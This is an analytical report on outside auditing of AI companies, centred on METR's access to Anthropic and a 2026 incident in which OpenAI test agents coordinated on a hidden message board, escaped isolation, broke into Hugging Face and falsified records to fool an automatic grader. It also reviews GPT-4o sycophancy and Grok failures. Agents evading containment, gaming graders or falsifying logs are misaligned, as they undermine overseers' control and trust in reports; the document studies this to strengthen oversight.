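In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, a METR team had started to get this access. Anthropic wants outsiders to understand its systems about as well as it does, because it cannot publish everything that bears on safety. The company was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

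Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks in its offices and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access was close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

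METR had set out its own terms a day earlier, on 14 October. They include the right to tell readers whether a company has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depend significantly on the redacted material. Readers can therefore learn that something was removed, whereas a company with a veto can keep an entire review from being published.

On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a fairly light review for METR under the old terms, which they had agreed to do before the change. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto or redact any part of their review, but it made no redactions. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but not its conclusions. Anthropic does not seem to have used its veto against any of the published METR reviews,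 though a review it had suppressed would not be on the list.

### Whether METR is independent enough

In a September essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges raised concerns about staffing, the social ties between the two organisations, and METR's access, which Anthropic can revoke.

METR takes no payment for assessments. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, it discloses in its reports any conflict it can't remove. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. Such rules deal with money much better than with friendships or shared beliefs, which could make an evaluator unintentionally lenient.

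METR's publications are a better reply to the worry about social ties. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, exposed a miscounted survey and criticised the wording of a risk report. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please would have had no reason to publish any of this. However, each time METR criticised the arguments, it still agreed that catastrophic risk was low. It may have been right, but a lenient evaluator might do the same, and outsiders who can't see the evidence have trouble telling the two apart.

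Two and a half full-time people can't look everywhere in a large company. Six people with their own access can do more, and evaluators from other organisations would bring different skills and different personal ties. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said when the new access began that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies can revoke access. The pledges don't require a company to let METR stay, and METR has admitted that its need for good relations affected its choices in the four-company assessment. A commenter on METR's summary of that assessment wrote that "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Anthropic has made a public promise, so removing METR would now embarrass it, but a company can also make access worse without anyone noticing,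 for example by declining more requests. A law requiring companies to have an auditor would only partly solve the problem if they could still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, as factories in Gujarat could.

### How much time evaluators have had

Companies now give outside evaluators more time than in 2025, when some had only days to test a model before release. The periods below are not strictly comparable, because some cover hands-on testing and others cover reading, questions and drafting.

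| Work | Time | Relation to release |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Less than a week | Before release |
| METR, pilot sabotage report (2025) | About 10 weeks | After release |
| METR, Opus 4.6 sabotage report (2026) | About 4 weeks | After release |
| METR, attack on Anthropic's monitors (2026) | 3 weeks | Not tied to a release |
| METR, Opus 4.6 automated research (2026) | About 9 weeks | After release |
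| METR, four companies (2026) | 4-week assessment, published about 9 weeks later | Not tied to a release |
| METR, acceleration at Anthropic (2026) | 11 weeks | Not tied to a release |

The longest evaluations were all ones that did not hold up a release, which is partly why METR got more time. Such evaluations are a reasonable way to study a company's general practices, but they can't stop a dangerous model from being released. METR's verdict on the models Anthropic had in mid-July appeared on 5 November, 113 days later. Major releases are usually about that far apart, so the next generation could have been in use before the public learned what METR thought of the last one.

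A company can benefit from an evaluation weeks before the public does. METR began its review of automated research on 6 March and sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March. The review was not public until 8 May, more than six weeks later. During that time METR wrote two drafts, and Anthropic commented on them and checked them for confidential information.

Embedding evaluators should shorten the first part of this process, because evaluators with their own accounts don't have to ask for each document and can begin studying a model when employees start using it. More staff would also help. The 11-week study took about 28 person-weeks, which six people could in theory finish in under five weeks, though interviews and analysis rarely divide that evenly. Starting early would also cover models that a company uses internally but never releases, which a check tied to public release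 would miss.

Embedding evaluators would do less to shorten the delay before publication, because they would still have to make sense of ambiguous evidence and the company would still have to check what they may reveal. Deeper access could lengthen the delay by giving the company more to redact. Embedding can get a warning to the company in time for a release if the evaluators start early enough. But METR has no power to delay a model, so the company can ignore the warning, and the public may not hear of it until weeks later.

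## The Hugging Face incident, investigated by OpenAI and by outsiders

METR and Anthropic arranged their reviews in advance. An accident is a harder test of outside access, because the company has just been wrong about its own systems and has only days to decide what outsiders may see. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability coordinated with each other without permission and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI and a small outside team both investigated and published their findings on 26 August. They studied the same event and shared some of the data, so it is easier than usual to tell what each kind of inquiry added.

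### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from the other agents. But OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the incident that the agents had been leaving each other messages on an internal server since May. Late that month, an internal team noticed an agent using this improvised message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server to communicate, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

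On 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the server. Staff then took it offline and rebuilt it after discovering that the agents had gained administrator control. Testing resumed on 7 July, although the leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board or what it meant. By 8 July the agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

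Hugging Face says it cut off the intruders on 13 July, and it announced the attack on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about suspicious activity inside OpenAI led its staff to files containing Hugging Face login details. The two companies compared findings the next day and found that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

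OpenAI therefore took nine days from the first break-in to link the attack to its own agents, and the victim had stopped the attack long before then. This is a poor result for internal iteration, whose main advantage is supposed to be that the company sees problems first. OpenAI did see this problem first, in May and June, but nobody with the power to stop the tests understood it.

OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June the staff on call let the test continue. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the work if they receive one of the most serious alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. Both changes sound sensible, but the outside investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to improve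 them, so readers have only the company's word that the changes would have worked.

### Two reports on one event

The outside team was two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They sought to answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted on the day both reports came out that OpenAI's was broader in scope but shorter.

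| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Investigators | OpenAI staff, with outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike | Three outside researchers |
| Period | April to July 2026 | Almost entirely 7–13 July |
| Main questions | How the agents got out, why safeguards failed, what OpenAI will change | What the agents did, why they joined in, whether they hid their actions |
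| Disclosed only here | The missed warnings of May and June; the role of training; the plan of action | How many agents took part; their reasons; changes they made to records of their own actions |

OpenAI could look much further back than the outsiders. It searched millions of records from earlier training and testing, and found that training had sometimes rewarded the main model for cheating and for probing the systems around it. Both behaviors became more common as training went on. The test made the problem worse, because some of its tasks were probably impossible. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

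OpenAI also volunteered facts that made it look bad, including the 27 June decision to let the test continue. The outsiders could not have reported this decision because the agreement did not let them examine the company's handling of the incident. The internal inquiry was better on causes and missed chances to intervene, at least in the parts OpenAI chose to publish.

The outsiders gave a much fuller account of the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They generally recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. A search found between three and six agents that briefly considered warning a human, and none that warned one.

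The reports are hard to reconcile on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters for prevention because a company that thinks its models are trying to deceive the grader has to protect its means of checking them, as well as hide the answers better.

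Second, OpenAI writes that it observed agents trying to tamper with the record, but that none of these attempts affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues, however, examined transcripts, each a log of one agent's actions and reasoning, and found that in at least 96 of them, about 7%, the agent had falsified the record of some of its actions. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests aimed at the grader, not at human investigators.

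Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use different logs from the ones it gave the outsiders, or if OpenAI was referring only to other runs. Neither report settles this. The outsiders did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not respond to it, while OpenAI had received a draft of theirs on 19 August, a week earlier. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have been less worried about whether OpenAI's logs can be trusted.

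Neither report contains the exact instructions that OpenAI gave the agents, but the outsiders say that the instructions allowed only one way to solve each task and warned that any other way would fail. Forlini asked OpenAI about the missing instructions and got no reply.

### The terms of the outside investigation

Shortly before it started this investigation, METR had published a proposal for investigations of this kind. METR wanted AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it, according to The Decoder. The agreement with OpenAI, reached on 29 July, was narrower. Six of the seven questions resembled ones in METR's proposal, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

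The agreement left out the proposal's questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

OpenAI set the period under study as 26 June to 13 July. It said that agents first gained administrator control of the internal server on 26 June and made their last significant attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. The outside investigators could not check whether agents had gained that control earlier, and in practice they saw almost nothing from before 7 July.

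As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models, worth roughly $400,000 in this case. The team could request records but not search OpenAI's systems, and it could not run the unreleased model that had led the attack. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using that model. The team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming.

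The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI then invited the team back twice, making six days in all, and the evidence improved each time.

| Visit | Records available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts at first, then 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | Too little to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts and message board | A better account of events, and evidence that most of the relevant transcripts were missing |
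| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | More than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board; discovery of the falsified records |

The team itself checked how incomplete its transcripts were. During the second visit, it randomly sampled 100 messages, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face. It could find the author of only 3 of those 15 in the transcripts it had. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30%, and then offered a much larger set. The team then sampled another 100 messages from the full period and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them.

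The investigation is good evidence for letting outsiders in early and letting them come back. The outside team started eight days after OpenAI disclosed its role, while the company was still collecting data, so a complaint about missing records could still change what it collected. OpenAI also used some of the team's work in its own report. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the public would have received a vague report based on transcripts the company had selected, and the falsified records might never have come to light.

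OpenAI could have provided the fuller data sooner. The team had asked for a broader set on 3 August but offered to continue without it if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying that assembling everything would take much longer. The near-complete set arrived on 15 August, 11 days before publication, and the team never repeated several analyses from the earlier visits on it.

Time was also short because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, which was too much for three people to read. The team gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model and one of the two that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that a careful person would not have made. One missed a large part of the data, and another described a plainly malicious act in innocent terms. The team saw no sign that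 the model had deliberately misled them, but could not rule it out. Earlier experiments had suggested that outside auditors who rely on AI may inherit its errors, and here the auditors also depended on an AI system supplied by the company under investigation.

### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics object that an inquiry can't be independent if its subject chooses the questions, the dates and what the public may read. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI dictated the terms and provided data on only one week of the agents' activity. Some critics blame OpenAI, not the investigators, for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. They want investigators of serious AI incidents to have the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates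 air crashes in the United States, and they want a law to require this if companies refuse.

The published terms support much of this. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the agreement. The team's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations, so the team paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld some background on how it had trained and used the main model. It commented on drafts over more than three weeks, and the team changed some of the report's emphasis and tone in response.

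Wijk and colleagues admit that two concerns affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. METR needs good relations with companies, a need that had also influenced its four-company assessment, and the team worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in after an accident. The team stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for the admission, but outsiders can't tell which sentences would have been different without these concerns.

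The investigators nevertheless called the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI had let competent outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, during a crisis. It had tripled their time on site and, at their request, raised the limits on how fast they could analyse the data. They also say that, apart from the redactions they describe, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

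The report deserves considerable trust on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. The team tested whether its data was complete, published results that made the company's models look alarming, and reached a different explanation of the agents' motive. The team had much less independence in choosing what to investigate. It could not ask whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in June or whether the new safeguards would work, the questions that bear most directly on whether the company's own checks are reliable.

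### What other researchers found

One of the excluded questions, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, got a partial answer within about two weeks. In late August, a group of researchers searching the internet for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a little-used German-language site for programmers, and gave their findings to Reuters. The group included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader. The agents, apparently OpenAI's, were using the site to trade answers on a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

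Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, dates the first posts to 24 May. A human moderator cleaned them up on 2 June. Two weeks later the agents came back and made about 13,000 edits in a week, then stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had shut them down. One more burst of activity followed on 1 and 2 July. Nearly all of this happened before 26 June, the first day the outside investigation covered.

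An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that incident. The spokesperson added that the company had acted in good faith by working with outside experts and had disclosed relevant incidents. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks without disclosing it, and that the events closely resembled the lead-up to the July attack.

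OpenAI may be right that the two incidents were separate, but readers needed to hear about both to know how often its agents escaped supervision. Several OpenAI researchers had told the METR and Redwood team that these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. The team mentioned this in a footnote, and its agreement did not allow it to go further.

Volunteers then found more sites that agents had used. Fortune (2026) counted 12 within days of the first report and noted that outsiders had again revealed the scale of the problem. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its agents targeted some other sites during the July incident, though less seriously than Hugging Face.

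The volunteers had no special access, but unlike the team in OpenAI's offices, they could look where they liked and publish what they found. They could find only what the agents had left in public, and could not examine the agents' reasoning or say for certain which company's models were responsible. Their discovery is a strong argument against letting a company alone set the scope of an inquiry, but a weaker one against embedded evaluators, who, unlike outsiders, could have connected the wiki to OpenAI's internal records.

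### Questions from senators

In his letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seven questions and requested answers by 24 September. He wanted a list of every incident in which the company's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation, partly because an OpenAI employee had told *Time* that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". Blumenthal also requested a list of every site the agents had used, and asked when OpenAI had learned of them and when its board's Safety and Security Committee had heard about the breaches.

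The third question was whether OpenAI had restricted the outside investigation, denied any requests for data, or shared anything about the German wiki. The public reports already show that OpenAI set the dates and did not supply the broader data when the team first asked, though it later provided most of what the team wanted. They do not show whether anyone at OpenAI considered extending the investigation to the wiki.

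Blumenthal also asked about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September while disclosing that it was "less monitorable" than earlier models. The senator's two questions were how technical changes to the model would affect oversight and why OpenAI had released it so soon after the attack. Reduced monitorability affects future investigations as well as daily monitoring, because the METR and Redwood team got most of its evidence about motives from the agents' written reasoning. If later models reveal less of their reasoning, even an investigator with full access would have trouble explaining their actions. Blumenthal saw the episode as support for mandatory independent audits, which the senator's proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require.

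Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, also sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hawley called it reckless that testing continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour. The grounds for this criticism came from OpenAI's own report. That is uncomfortable for anyone who wants companies to publish frank accounts of their mistakes, because a less frank report would have given Hawley less to criticise.

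OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to Blumenthal's letter. A company faces no penalty for ignoring a letter from a single senator, so such a letter can draw attention to gaps in an investigation but can't force the company to fill them.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

At the start of October it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's side of it. On 8 October the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that the way OpenAI had handled their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outsiders.

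Each of the three gave a different account of the allegations. Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied, as quoted in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). According to the letter, the company was making its rules for the investigation as it went along, and Korbak had tried to follow the rules in place at the time.

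Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. The letter states that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents, kept managers informed, and understood that senior leaders supported the work. Wang's case concerned an executive's email account that OpenAI had let Wang access for recruiting. According to the letter, Wang had asked for the access to end, but the IT department failed to remove it. The letter also says that Wang opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking information to *The Information*, a news site that had reported on the technology behind Astra.

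OpenAI responded publicly the next day, saying that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told reporters that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and it did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

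The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. OpenAI could have dismissed Korbak because it thought Korbak's messages to METR broke confidentiality rules, without objecting to any safety concern Korbak had raised. The rules could also have been a pretext. There is not enough public evidence to tell which explanation is right. As of 9 October, OpenAI had not disclosed which information the researchers had mishandled, who had received it, or which policies they had broken. It is also unclear whether the same reasons applied to all three, or whether anything Korbak told METR went beyond what the investigation required. The researchers' account is more detailed, but they too have an interest in how the story sounds, and outsiders have not seen the messages.

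The case is relevant to audits whoever is right, because the effect on other employees is the same either way. The METR and Redwood team relied on staff to explain how OpenAI had assembled the data and what was missing from it. These employees have to decide many times a day how much to tell an auditor. If a colleague has just lost a job after similar conversations, and nobody knows which rule the colleague broke, it is safest to answer narrowly and volunteer nothing. An auditor would then learn less, even if the company had not formally reduced the auditor's access.

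A company must be able to punish employees who leak its secrets, and an auditor's presence shouldn't excuse a leak. The researchers' letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would protect both the employees and the secrets. OpenAI could also give written reasons for such dismissals and let someone outside the management line review them. The three researchers' first recommendation is that OpenAI keep its September pledge to admit embedded evaluators. They feared the company would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or to let auditors see much less.

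## Cases in which companies' internal checks failed or held

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI failed first to detect a problem and then to act on it. In May, its staff missed the meaning of the agents' message board. In June, they understood more but let the test continue.

Outside auditors can help find problems by looking where the company did not. If the company already knows about a problem, another report may change nothing unless the auditor can publish it or somebody can impose a penalty. The best-documented cases from 2023 to 2026 include problems that companies missed, problems they knew about but did not fix, and two releases that they held back.

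### ChatGPT becomes a flatterer

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their own good. It flattered them and endorsed their anger and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations about hunger at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

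OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check that the update had passed. Automated tests measured personality and skills such as maths and coding. Experienced staff talked to the model. Safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and measured how they liked it.

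None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release the update measured sycophancy, although it had researchers working on related problems and its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discourages flattery. Some staff testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good test scores and happy users, and released the update.

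OpenAI had started to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. It now thinks this made the model more agreeable, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. When OpenAI then asked a sample of users whether they liked the result, their approval probably reflected the same bias, even though trials on real users are meant to reveal what laboratory tests miss.

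By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. On 2 May it published a detailed account and promised to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good. No outside body could plausibly have corrected the mistake faster.

An audit of the update itself would probably not have prevented the mistake. OpenAI considered the change too subtle to announce, so a rule covering only major releases would have missed it. An outside tester with misgivings would also have had to weigh them against the same favourable scores. An audit of OpenAI's testing process in the preceding months would have had a better chance. The auditor could have compared the Model Spec with the list of tests that could block a release and asked which of those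 tests covered sycophancy. OpenAI might have disregarded the answer, as it overruled its own testers, but it would have had to give one before the update reached 500 million people.

### A bad change to Grok's instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which has a public account on the social network X. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some of the code behind that account. This brought back old instructions, and Grok began to post antisemitic messages and call itself "MechaHitler". The change was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

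xAI's statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, dates the company's own discovery to the morning of 8 July. The posts were public, so anyone on X could see them too. Engineers then experimented with the instructions to find out which lines were responsible. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI removed the old code and published the new instructions.

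Musk offered other explanations. On 9 July he said Grok had been too compliant with users. Three days later he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the instructions, but that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) reports. If he was right, deleting a few lines of the instructions only hid a fault in the underlying model. An auditor with access to that model could have repeated xAI's experiments and found out which explanation was right, but the public had only two incompatible statements from the same company.

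This was a brief failure to detect. A safety test before release could not have caught the fault, which came from a later change, but an auditor who examined how xAI approved such changes might have. In May 2025, Grok had brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised that staff would no longer be able to change them without review. In June, an auditor could have checked whether the new review existed and whether it also covered the code that feeds instructions to Grok.

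### Grok undresses people in photographs

The next failure at xAI lasted much longer. In December 2025 the company merged its image-editing tools into X, so that anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph and Grok would post the result publicly. Users asked it to undress women and children. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

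Estimates of how many were sexual depend on the method. Conger and colleagues at *The New York Times* used two AI models to identify sexualised images of women, checked a selection by hand, and cautiously estimated 1.8 million. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 images, counted men and children as well, and estimated just over three million. It found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. Because 101 is a small count, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000 through chance alone.

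Little of this surprised people inside the company. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of them anonymous. Safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. A person who worked on the image generator had often seen requests to undress someone since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. In June, a post on X complaining about such edits got more than 27 million views.

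The staff responsible for preventing this had little power to do so. xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, and safety staff at X struggled to find the right contact at xAI. X's filters looked for copies of known illegal images, so they did not automatically recognise new ones. Three senior employees responsible for safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving. X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted, according to sources cited by KEYT, a Californian television station.

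People outside xAI quickly noticed that Grok was producing sexualized images. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January, and Computer Weekly (2026) reports that 53% of the images it examined showed people in "minimal attire". Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) found no acknowledgement from the company or from Musk by 2 January. Some people mistook a message from Grok for an official apology, but a user had asked the chatbot to write it.

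On 8 January X limited Grok's image-making on its platform to paying users. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and within three days X told Ofcom that the Grok account could no longer create intimate images of people. Other governments and the press were also pressing X, so the investigation may not have prompted the change. The new limits did not at first cover Grok's app or website. The News International cites Reuters tests in which Grok still sexualised people when told that they had not consented (*UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026)). In June an investigation found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's platform (International Business Times UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026)).

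An outside tester would have found this flaw in minutes with an ordinary account. The nonprofit Common Sense Media tested Grok and rated its risk "Unacceptable" in *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), but not until 22 January. X was already subject to outside audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess their risks every year and have independent auditors check their safeguards (Scott and Jahangir, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026). The Act also requires an assessment before a platform introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) argues that these rules should have helped prevent the scandal.

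Better detection would have added little, because the company had ignored what it knew. It also had a reason to do so, since Grok's daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December. An auditor could have changed the outcome only by telling the public in advance or by reporting to a regulator ready to stop the launch.

### Meta's written rules for chatbots

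In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, that told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, offer false medical info* (Horwitz, 2025) reports that the document allowed bots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

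Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, and removed the passages about romantic talk with children after Reuters asked about them that month. A spokesman called those examples mistaken and inconsistent with company policy, and acknowledged that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta would not show Reuters the revised document, so readers couldn't check the correction.

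More reviewers of the same kind would probably not have helped, because several departments had read the rules and let them pass. An auditor would have needed to see only the document, not a model, and any reasonable standard for child safety would have ruled out that sentence. The case also shows the limits of auditing a company against its own policies, since a bot that flirted with a child would have passed such an audit.

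### Eleven months without a filter at Anthropic

In May 2025 Anthropic began using filters that block its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. The filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers, because this traffic carried a label meant only for internal use. The label also turned off logging of anything the filters would have flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access without the filters over the next eleven months and produced about 133 million exchanges.

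Anthropic had stated in one description of its safeguards that it manually vetted users who were exempt from the filters. In fact, the contractors' employers did the vetting, and Anthropic now says that many of these companies could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic published its first full risk report, which rated the risk from this kind of misuse very low. The report (Anthropic, February 2026) examines jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model or its filters, but it does not consider the platforms where users were exempt from the filters.

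Anthropic closed the gap in April and disclosed it on 14 August, when it also raised its February rating from "very low" to "low". To look for misuse, it had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors whose job was to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen deliberate attacks, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

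That is reassuring, but it depends on whether Sonnet 5 flagged the right conversations, since people read only 92 of them. In other audits, results have varied a good deal with the model that did the checking. Anthropic also argues that most conversations were too short to help someone build a weapon. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *Anthropic Risk Report*, because a group may lack just one piece of knowledge, which a short conversation could supply.

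An audit had the best chance of catching this failure out of all of them, because it lasted long enough for even a yearly audit to fall within it. An auditor could have asked for a list of every route by which people reach the models, and then for the filters' records on each. The records for the contractors' platforms would have been empty, which should have made the auditor suspicious because some people there were deliberately asking for dangerous biological information.

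To find the gap, however, the auditor would have had to ask about the filters. METR closely reviewed other parts of the February report while the gap was open, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) dealt with whether AI could automate research, so it had no reason to look for the gap. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of these reports, but The Next Web noted that it had not done so.

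In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover a second problem with the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key, which they used to reach models outside their assigned work. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, but the flaw had been open for several weeks.

### OpenAI's promises on computing power and criticism

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything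 close to its promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

The promise set no yearly amounts, so nobody could point to a date on which OpenAI had broken it. An auditor could have compared what the team requested with what it received, probably within a few days. But the team's leaders already knew about the shortfall and could not get it fixed, so this too was mainly a failure to act. An audit would have helped mostly by informing the public before the team collapsed.

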